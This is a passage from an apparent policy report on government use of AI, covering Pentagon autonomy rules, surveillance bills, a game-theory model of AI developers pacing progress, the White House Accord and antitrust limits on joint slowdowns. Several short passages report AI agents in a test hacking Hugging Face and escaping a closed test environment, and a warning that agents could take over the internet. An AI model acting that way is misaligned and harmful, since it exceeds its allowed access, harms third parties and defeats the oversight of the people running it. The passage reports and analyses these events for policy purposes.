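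After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, training a limit into a model can make a company a supply-chain risk. Developers therefore have a reason to set limits only in written terms, where they are hardest to enforce. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the court found Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and future updates sufficient to uphold the designation, even after the government dropped its claim about remote control. Every developer has that ability over its own models. If OpenAI trained its models to enforce its own exclusions and the Pentagon objected, the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI.

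An outside inspector with a security clearance could check the logs, so the developer would not have to trust the Pentagon's word. This would not require the Pentagon to let a company watch its missions or have any say over operations. Neither side has an obvious reason to propose this alone, because a company that insists on inspection can lose the contract to one that doesn't.

### Leaving the decision to the legislature

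Even if the Pentagon is right that a company should not decide what the military may do, that does not mean the Pentagon should decide alone. Congress can forbid a use, permit it, or permit it under conditions, and its members answer to voters. A statute would also apply whichever developer supplied the model, so the military could not avoid a limit by switching developers. Every contract that permits "any lawful use" would then include the limit automatically.

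For designations, § 3252 already requires the Secretary to tell the relevant congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters, and Lin found that none of them contained this explanation. A duty to inform Congress does little if the executive can meet it with a form letter and the committees don't insist on more.

Congress is slow and may never vote on a particular use. Somebody has to set limits in the meantime, and doing nothing favours whoever already has the system. The best defence of a developer's refusal is that it can fill this gap by delaying a use, or at least drawing attention to it, before officials come to depend on it. In Anthropic's case, the refusal probably did more to draw attention than to delay use. The dispute put contract terms that the public would otherwise never have seen into court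 records and opinion polls.

Legislators may also choose badly. They could authorise surveillance that most of the public opposes, or ban an autonomous defence that would have saved a ship's crew. A developer could still refuse to help with the surveillance, just as some companies now decline legal business. With public rules in place, its refusal would be a matter of conscience rather than a substitute for those rules, and the government would have less reason to treat it as a threat.

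Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for the two purposes that Anthropic refused to allow. If the full D.C. Circuit struck down the remaining designation, Anthropic could compete for military work again, but the Pentagon could still insist that developers allow any lawful use and buy from one that agreed.

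## What laws could bring government use of AI under public control?

When a contract permits any lawful use, only the law limits what an agency does with a model. Constitutional rights and the laws of war apply whatever tool an official uses, but few American statutes regulate how agencies use AI. Most of the specific rules are executive branch policies, which the executive branch can change without a vote in Congress.

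### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The best known of these policies is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It binds the armed forces and the Pentagon's own agencies, but not the CIA or the police. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the people who command or operate a weapon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that this does not mean a person has to control the weapon. The directive therefore permits fully autonomous weapons. An officer can assess an area, decide to send the weapon there, and leave it to find its own targets.

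Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a crewed ship. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons.

Most targeting software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's 2012 directive. The directive defined it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to FAS's *Weapons Autonomy*. Maven doesn't meet that definition because a commander approves the targets it proposes, even if the commander has only minutes for each one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating the whole chain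 of software behind a strike as a weapon system would require a new definition.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing. The deadline was 3 September, but officials were still revising the directive late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report relaying the Washington Post.

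The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new version describes an expected shift from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The public can't check that against the new doctrine because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

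### Civil agencies and Europe

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI for civil agencies. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences, such as refusing someone a benefit. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its effects, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to protect their data and avoid dependence on one vendor. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the high-impact practices.

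The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, loosened its AI directive in the autumn of 2026. Its chief AI officer may now waive any of the directive's requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", as long as the exception breaks no law or government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The department kept its ban on relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches and denials of benefits, but that ban is easy to satisfy because an officer who reads a model's summary and agrees with it can say that he made the decision himself.

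The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies. It bans some uses and restricts live facial recognition by police. But it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. If a government uses a military system for ordinary policing, the act applies to that use.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to national security activities, although those must still respect international law. The United States signed in 2024, but the convention binds a country only once it ratifies.

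### What a contract clause can't do

Few statutes cover these uses, so contract clauses have been serving in place of law. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) shows how much can depend on a few words in those clauses. OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement in March 2026 to say that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign group's contacts, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans. The analyst can say that the surveillance of Americans was incidental and therefore not intentional.

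The clause also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman reads this as letting the Pentagon decide what the law requires while it is using the system. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees usually has to keep working and claim compensation later. Many AI deals appear to be "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the usual purchasing rules, in which a company has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches the military through another contractor, as Claude did through Palantir, the developer's own agreement may not govern how the military uses it.

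Someone whose records the agency searched is not a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it, even if she learns what it says. The developer can cancel the whole service, but that would not undo the search, and the government might keep using the system anyway. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

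Contract clauses are also easy to change, and they expire. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the March amendment by posting a staff memo on X. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was for two years, and any restriction in it would have ended then. The next supplier could accept looser terms. Altman told his staff that he assumed at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

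Tillipman thinks a developer's technical controls may protect people better than the wording does. OpenAI says it runs the Pentagon's models in its own cloud deployment, with filters it can update, so it could block a forbidden request before the model answers. But in a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The General Services Administration has drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies, which would bar models from refusing requests because of their supplier's "discretionary policies".

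Purchasing rules could help control government use of AI. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* points out that developers settle a system's architecture, testing and means of human oversight early, and that these are expensive to change later. A government can influence these choices in time by writing legal duties into its tender. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) adds that the Pentagon buys so much technology that its terms can spread well beyond the military. But the buyer can use that influence to remove safeguards as easily as to add them. Purchasing rules are therefore better suited to carrying out limits that a legislature has already set than to deciding what those limits should be.

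### Bills on lethal force

The proposal that has advanced furthest in Congress is part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defence policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework would put the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The framework would also require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures and near misses, and would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

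The framework does not require a human to decide on each target, and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would have to check whether the weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The House's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

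The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version got 50 of the 60 votes it needed on a procedural motion, and the Senate has not taken it up since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee leaders were still negotiating a joint text when Congress returned from Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If they don't agree, both bills expire on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that adopted his proposal, so his proposal would probably come back.

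The administration has opposed a stricter rule abroad. Draft rules on autonomous weapons, discussed at United Nations talks in Geneva in September, would have required a person to verify each target identified by AI before a strike. The American and Russian delegations had that requirement removed, along with the words "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for binding rules, warned that the changes could lead to more civilian deaths and less accountability.

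In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies. He would ban their use against Americans at home, including by the police. Elsewhere, the weapons and the systems that direct them would have to be subject to courts, legislation and senior officers. A court or legal panel could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the systems to recognise and obey legitimate oversight. Amodei has a commercial interest in such a statute, because it would also bind the rivals that took over his company's Pentagon business.

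An off switch could let a judge ground a fleet of drones that a president had sent against demonstrators. But the judge couldn't review each shot, and a weapon whose radio was jammed might never receive the order to stop.

Training a model to refuse plainly unlawful orders would work even without a connection. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey such orders. But a model could judge an order only from the order itself and the data it has. It could refuse to bomb a building labelled as a school, but at Minab the database still described the school as a military compound. A statute would also have to require the training, because the D.C. Circuit held that limits a supplier trains into its model can make it a supply-chain risk. A refusal required by Congress would no longer be the supplier's discretionary policy.

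### Bills on data and disclosure

The Senate committee chose weaker protection against domestic surveillance than it could have. The Arms Control Association notes that proposals from other Democratic senators, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, addressed such surveillance more specifically than the Coons-Reed text.

Other bills would directly restrict the government's use of bought data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Democratic senator Ron Wyden and Republican Rand Paul first introduced in 2021, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported it. The House passed a version by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei also wants Congress to close this loophole.

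Congress could instead regulate what an agency does with data it already has. In the same month, an amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans in communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. A warrant rule for AI analysis would apply the same principle to location records, purchases and other bulk data.

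Neither rule is much use if nobody learns how agencies use AI. US civil agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The EU's AI Act will create a public register of high-risk systems, but systems used for policing, migration and border control will be listed in a section closed to the public.

For classified uses, reports to a few legislators have to take the place of a public register. Successive defence acts have required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving its reviews. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon should also have to tell them when a waiver lasts longer than expected. These duties concern weapons, so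 they would not require the Pentagon to report that an office had started using a language model to read Americans' records. A broader assessment of the Pentagon's AI, due by January 2028, is mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, although a small intelligence unit could do a great deal with fewer.

Legislators can also ask the companies for information. But Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that in November Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests from Congress and work with it on them. Suppliers that depend on government contracts may therefore be reluctant to volunteer much information.

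### A protest and a month of location records

Suppose 10,000 people march past a federal building one evening and about 20 of them break in. A federal agency wants to buy a month of location records for every phone in the city. A model would list the phones at the march, work out each owner's address from where the phone is at night, and summarise where else the owner went, such as a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting.

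Current law would do little to stop this. Agencies have held that they don't need a warrant for location records they buy. The Privacy Act restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement, and the break-in gives the agency a crime to investigate. The agency could make the same argument under a clause against intentional surveillance.

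| What the agency does | Ban on buying the records | Warrant rule for searching them |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a month of records for the whole city | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Searches records it already holds | Allowed | Needs a warrant |
| Pays a company to search its own records and send a list of names | Allowed, unless the ban also covers services | Needs a warrant if the rule covers contractors |

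Under the warrant rule, the agency would have to justify its search to a judge. Only one in 500 marchers broke in, too few to justify suspecting any particular marcher. The agency could instead ask only for the phones that were within a few metres of the broken door during the ten minutes of the break-in. If there were 60 such phones and every intruder carried one, one in three would belong to an intruder. A judge might well approve that search, which would not cover the other 9,940 marchers.

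The rule should cover any search for people in bulk records, whatever software the agency uses. If it covered only "AI analysis", the agency could use an ordinary mapping program to list every phone in a square and look up the names afterwards.

The warrant rule handles the case better because it applies however the agency got the data. But it is harder to enforce than a rule on purchases, because a purchase leaves an invoice, while an illegal search is noticed only if the system keeps logs and somebody reads them. A legislature that could pass only one should probably choose the warrant rule and require outside audits of the logs. Passing both would keep most of the records off the agency's computers, where a later government might search them under different rules.

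### Objections from the military and the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies get real value from commercial data, according to a 2022 report by a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence. The panel also warned that such data could identify everyone at a protest. A Lawfare essay suggests that AI analysis of public information might be what agencies need to find real threats. It also seems odd to forbid the FBI to buy data that an advertiser can buy.

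Constitutional limits apply to the state because, unlike an advertiser buying the same data, it can arrest people. Congress can also restrict the companies that sell data. A 2024 law forbids data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A warrant rule could copy its emergency provision from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the Attorney General authorise urgent surveillance and apply to a judge within seven days.

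The military's main objection to requiring human decisions is that they can be too slow. Its new targeting doctrine says that fast wars and enemy advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A ship facing forty missiles at once could be sunk if the law required a human decision on each one. This is a good argument against such a law for missile defence, but a weaker one for a planned strike on a building, where the planners may have had weeks. A statute can treat the two differently, as the directive already does, and require a person to choose where and for how long an autonomous defence may fire.

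The Lawfare essay raises the possibility that autonomous weapons might also reduce casualties. The Senate committee's incident records would help test that if the Pentagon also recorded how often people made the same mistakes.

The remaining worry is that Congress will write rules that soon make no sense. Unlike the directive, which can change in months, a bad statute may last for decades. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could keep a waiver and let detailed rules expire after one or two years. But a divided Congress might let a good limit lapse, freeing the Pentagon to do what the law had forbidden. A safer version would keep the basic bans permanent and let only the technical requirements expire.

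## Can developers agree among themselves to slow down?

None of these bills would slow the companies that build the models. No American law limits how fast a developer may make its models more capable, so for now a general slowdown would have to come from the developers. In the payoff table, a promise to go slow was nearly worthless, but A and B chose only once and could not respond to each other's choices.

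### When restraint pays

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, anywhere between a full stop and a fixed maximum. A firm that pauses keeps its capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

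Each firm's profit rises as its own capability grows and falls as its rival's grows, but both earn more if they advance together. Going slowly therefore lowers profits even when neither firm falls behind. Here, pacing means that both firms stay exactly at the threshold as it advances, and racing means that both go at top speed forever.

Some invented numbers show when pacing pays more. Suppose that firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.25 a year, that profits grow at a rate of 0.2 when both race, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. With pacing, profits grow at only 0.1, but there is no risk. The model then gives these values, in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit:

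pacing = 1 / (0.25 − 0.1) = 6.67

racing = 1 / (0.25 − 0.2 + hazard)

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm may not survive to collect later profits. At a constant hazard of 0.05, or about a 5 percent chance of disaster each year, racing is worth 10 and both firms prefer it. At 0.2, or about 18 percent a year, racing is worth only 4. Racing and slowing down are worth the same at a hazard of 0.1.

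That is a lot of danger for a company to accept before slowing down becomes more profitable than racing. If executives think the risk is lower, no agreement will hold, because both firms earn more by racing than they would if both kept to the agreement. The calculation counts only the firms' own lost profits, but Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to others.

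### Why firms that prefer pacing may still race

Suppose the hazard is 0.2, so both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose also that when a firm races for a year, its own profit rises at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's falls at a rate of 0.3. When both race, these effects combine to give the 0.2 growth in each firm's profit.

If the leading firm slows down for a year while its rival races, it loses half a year's progress and its profit is about 22 percent lower from then on, but it avoids an 18 percent chance of losing everything. The lost profit outweighs the avoided risk, so the firm races. If the rival slows down too, its slower progress makes up for part of the leading firm's loss, and each firm's profit is only about 10 percent lower. Slowing down is then worthwhile. A firm that is level with its rival has even less reason to slow down alone, because the danger from the rival's model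 would remain.

Two outcomes are therefore stable. If each firm expects the other to pace, both pace and get 6.67, and if each expects the other to race, both race and get 4. With these numbers, pacing is stable at any hazard from 0.1 up, and racing is stable until the hazard reaches 0.25. Between those figures, the firms' shared interest in restraint makes it possible but does not guarantee it.

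One strategy that sustains pacing is for each firm to pace as long as both always have, and to race forever once either races. The threat is credible because racing is a sensible response to a rival that races.

Developers that let safety fall too far behind can also lose their reason to slow down, even though the danger is as great as ever. If the firms are already above the threshold, their existing models remain dangerous while they stop and wait for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 0.2, two level firms would wait only if safety needed no more than about two years to catch up. If it needed longer, they would do better to keep racing.

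Public statements can help more in this account than in the payoff table. When two outcomes are stable, anything that makes a rival's restraint more believable can help both companies move to the better one.

### What rivals cannot see

Developers often keep their best models private for months, so a rival may not notice a breach until long after it began. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, and the rival first sees the capability when it is deployed. During the delay, one firm can race in secret while the other keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the other firm responds, the firm that cheated has a lasting lead.

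The table uses the same invented numbers. Its last column gives the longest delay at which pacing can still last, according to their formulas.

| Yearly hazard | Both race | Both pace | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.67 | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.11 | 6.25 | 6.67 | About 5 months |
| 0.12 | 5.88 | 6.67 | About 11 months |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6.67 | Almost 6 years |
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 6.67 | Any delay |

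Secrecy is most damaging when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because a few months of hidden progress are then enough to make cheating worthwhile. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, which is nearly as long as the delay in the second row. At a hazard of 0.2, a few months would make no difference.

The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden AI model does nothing until its developer deploys it. A developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and unreleased models can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were running unreleased models in a test, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

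Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found in 2016 that information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. The results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so a leader that knows its rival's position learns how much safety it can give up and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep making choices, so they can also use the information to decide when to stop trusting each other.

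A developer might hurry if it knows exactly how close a rival is, but it might be reassured to know that the rival has kept to a limit. An outside evaluator could reassure rivals without giving them this reason to hurry, by confirming that a developer is within the limit but not publishing how capable its unreleased model is.

### What developers have offered so far

The table compares a research proposal from 2023 with what developers and their employees put forward in the summer and autumn of 2026.

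| | What it involves | Who checks | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinated pausing, 2023** | All developers stop certain work when one finds a dangerous ability | Nobody by default, or an auditor or regulator | Yes, after a failed test |
| **Employees' letter, July 2026** | A request for government help in developing tools for pacing | Nobody | No |
| **Amodei's essay, 12 September** | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and a proposal for joint limits | The evaluators | Only if developers adopt the joint limits |
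| **White House Accord, 29 September** | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | Company staff, an outside auditor and the board | No |

Of the proposals discussed here, only *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) has a definite trigger, which is a model failing a test for dangerous abilities such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons. The model's developer then stops training and releasing it, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers are told the result and do the same with their own similar models. Developers resume only after someone has analysed the ability and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

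A joint pause would give developers less reason to hide dangerous abilities in their models. A developer that finds one and stops alone falls behind, so it has a reason to test lightly or say nothing. If its rivals have to stop as well, it keeps its place. This works only if the rivals do stop, and Alaga and Schuett propose versions of a joint pause that rely on anything from public pressure to a legal duty. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models and tells the other developers when a model fails.

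The proposal leaves the most difficult terms open, including how bad a result must be and which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but people with very different ideas of what is sufficiently dangerous could agree with that. Participants would also have to stop releasing frontier models openly, because a developer can't restrict a model that others have already downloaded. Developers whose business depends on open models would have little reason to join.

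No such scheme existed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work after the attack on Hugging Face. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

### The letter and the essay

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. According to Fortune, the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The letter had 1,386 signatories by September. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

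The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder notes that they did not call for a pause. No company made any commitments. The letter is therefore weak evidence that its signatories would accept a particular limit. It may still have changed what developers expect of each other, since senior people at rival companies said publicly that they wanted the means to slow down.

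Developers would also have to decide what to measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or internationally, build AI above a specified level of capability. Developers could check whether they were keeping to such a limit, but they would first have to agree on the level and on a test for it.

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

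Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

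An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a developer, much as an employee does. Amodei gives METR as an example of an organisation that could do the job. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. If the company skips a check during training, embedded evaluators are more likely to find out than an assessor who sees only the finished model.

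Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. But a bank supervisor has legal powers, and the bank can't remove him. An evaluator who depends on a voluntary promise has only the access the company continues to allow, and might hesitate to publish a finding that could lead the company to end the arrangement. A company would find it harder to break the promise quietly if its evaluators could announce that they had lost access.

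The effect of evaluators on pacing also depends on who receives their reports. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts longer when a rival learns of a breach sooner. An evaluator who reports only to Anthropic's managers may make Anthropic safer, but gives OpenAI no new reason to trust Anthropic. The commitment to evaluators does not set a speed limit, though it could support one later.

### The White House Accord

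On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes much of the accord.

Each company will monitor its models, during both training and use, for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

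The Accord covers more companies than Amodei's pledge but requires less access. An auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the quoted text, while an embedded evaluator has to be there all the time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and does not specify a testing method. One company could therefore choose a strict auditor and another a lenient one, and outsiders would have trouble comparing the results.

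None of the four layers concerns speed, so a developer can meet every term while trying to train its next model before anyone else. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, the Accord leaves the developers' speed unchanged.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop common safety standards, and they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Their meetings could produce shared tests, which any later limit on the pace of development would need. The meetings also bring competitors together to discuss how they develop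 their products, and competition lawyers watch such discussions closely.

### Why a joint slowdown can be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, customers pay more or get less, so courts usually condemn the agreement without examining its effects in detail. Courts judge many other kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their subscribers would pay the same fee for older products, and none of the three would risk losing subscribers to a better product from the other two.

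Good intentions do not necessarily protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous.

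Developers could argue that their case differs from the engineers' because the engineers banned one form of price competition everywhere, while a pause might cover only models that had failed a particular test. They could also argue that the pause improves the product, since customers want models that don't attack other companies. It is uncertain how a court would respond, but it would probably be more receptive to a short pause to fix a shared fault than to a general limit on progress.

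A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the Sherman Act's ban covers agreements, so each company remains free to slow down alone. American courts also generally accept that a company may watch its competitors and match what they do, as long as it decides for itself. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms need no contract, since each responds to what it sees the other do. The law therefore leaves some room for companies to slow down without an agreement, but companies that can't discuss their plans will find it harder to settle on the same limit or to tell a misunderstanding from a breach.

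### Buist v. Anthropic

Amodei's essay led to a lawsuit within a week. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for Musk's xAI). They filed the suit on 18 September in the federal district court for Northern California and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

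The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they say this happened mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis confirmed their agreement. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

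Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety, but call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors that jointly petition the government, even when the rule they want would restrict competition. That protection should cover the request in the July letter, although the plaintiffs cite the letter as an early part of the coordination they allege.

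The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. An executive who publicly agrees with an essay has not necessarily agreed to do anything. Amodei presented coordinated limits as something that still needed government support, and the public statements do not specify a speed, a date or which models would be delayed. Private messages could show an agreement, if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them. The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss, which may be harder because Anthropic later announced two new models in November.

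Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. A successful plaintiff can collect three times the loss. Suppose ten million subscribers each missed an improvement worth $2 a month for six months. The loss would be $120 million and the award could be $360 million. That is small compared with what Anthropic spends on computing, but a company's lawyers must also consider claims by business customers, the cost of years in court and the exposure of internal documents. They may well advise the company to stay out of any meeting about the pace of development.

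### What the competition authorities say

Current and former officials from both parties doubt that developers need an exemption from competition law, but their comments, collected by Mondaq, do not rule out cooperation on safety.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep competitors out and the exemption to avoid being sued for it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate cooperation on safety. He promised a meeting to anyone at a leading developer who has a specific concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

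Two officials from the Biden administration reached similar conclusions. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make their own products safe, and that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

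Khan and Kanter are right that a company can fix its own model without anyone's permission. But a company that takes longer to do so loses ground to competitors that don't, and their argument doesn't solve this problem. Product law could reduce this disadvantage if it made carelessness expensive enough, but not for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds what any developer could pay.

Woodward pointed to a policy statement on cybersecurity that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2014. The agencies said that companies ran little antitrust risk by sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it. The statement did not cover prices, output, costs or business plans. In 2015 Congress added a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information.

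This model suits some AI risks well. If OpenAI finds the flaw that let its agents get out of a closed test environment, it can describe the flaw to Anthropic without revealing when its next model will be ready. Developers could also share the signs of a misuse campaign or a method for detecting deceptive behaviour. This would let them fix problems faster, so they would give up less by being careful.

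The cybersecurity model is a poor fit for pacing. According to Mondaq, discussions of capabilities, release dates, investment in training and the pace of innovation carry more legal risk. Yet Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that restraint will last only if rivals know something about each other's unreleased capabilities. An independent evaluator could reduce this conflict by collecting the sensitive details and telling other developers only whether each company had kept its own commitment. Alaga and Schuett likewise suggest that a third party could avoid some antitrust problems, but companies that use an intermediary to carry out a common limit may still have an agreement under antitrust law.

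### For and against an exemption

Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. Such a waiver would let developers discuss a possible joint limit, which they could then ask the government to impose, but it would not let them slow down together.
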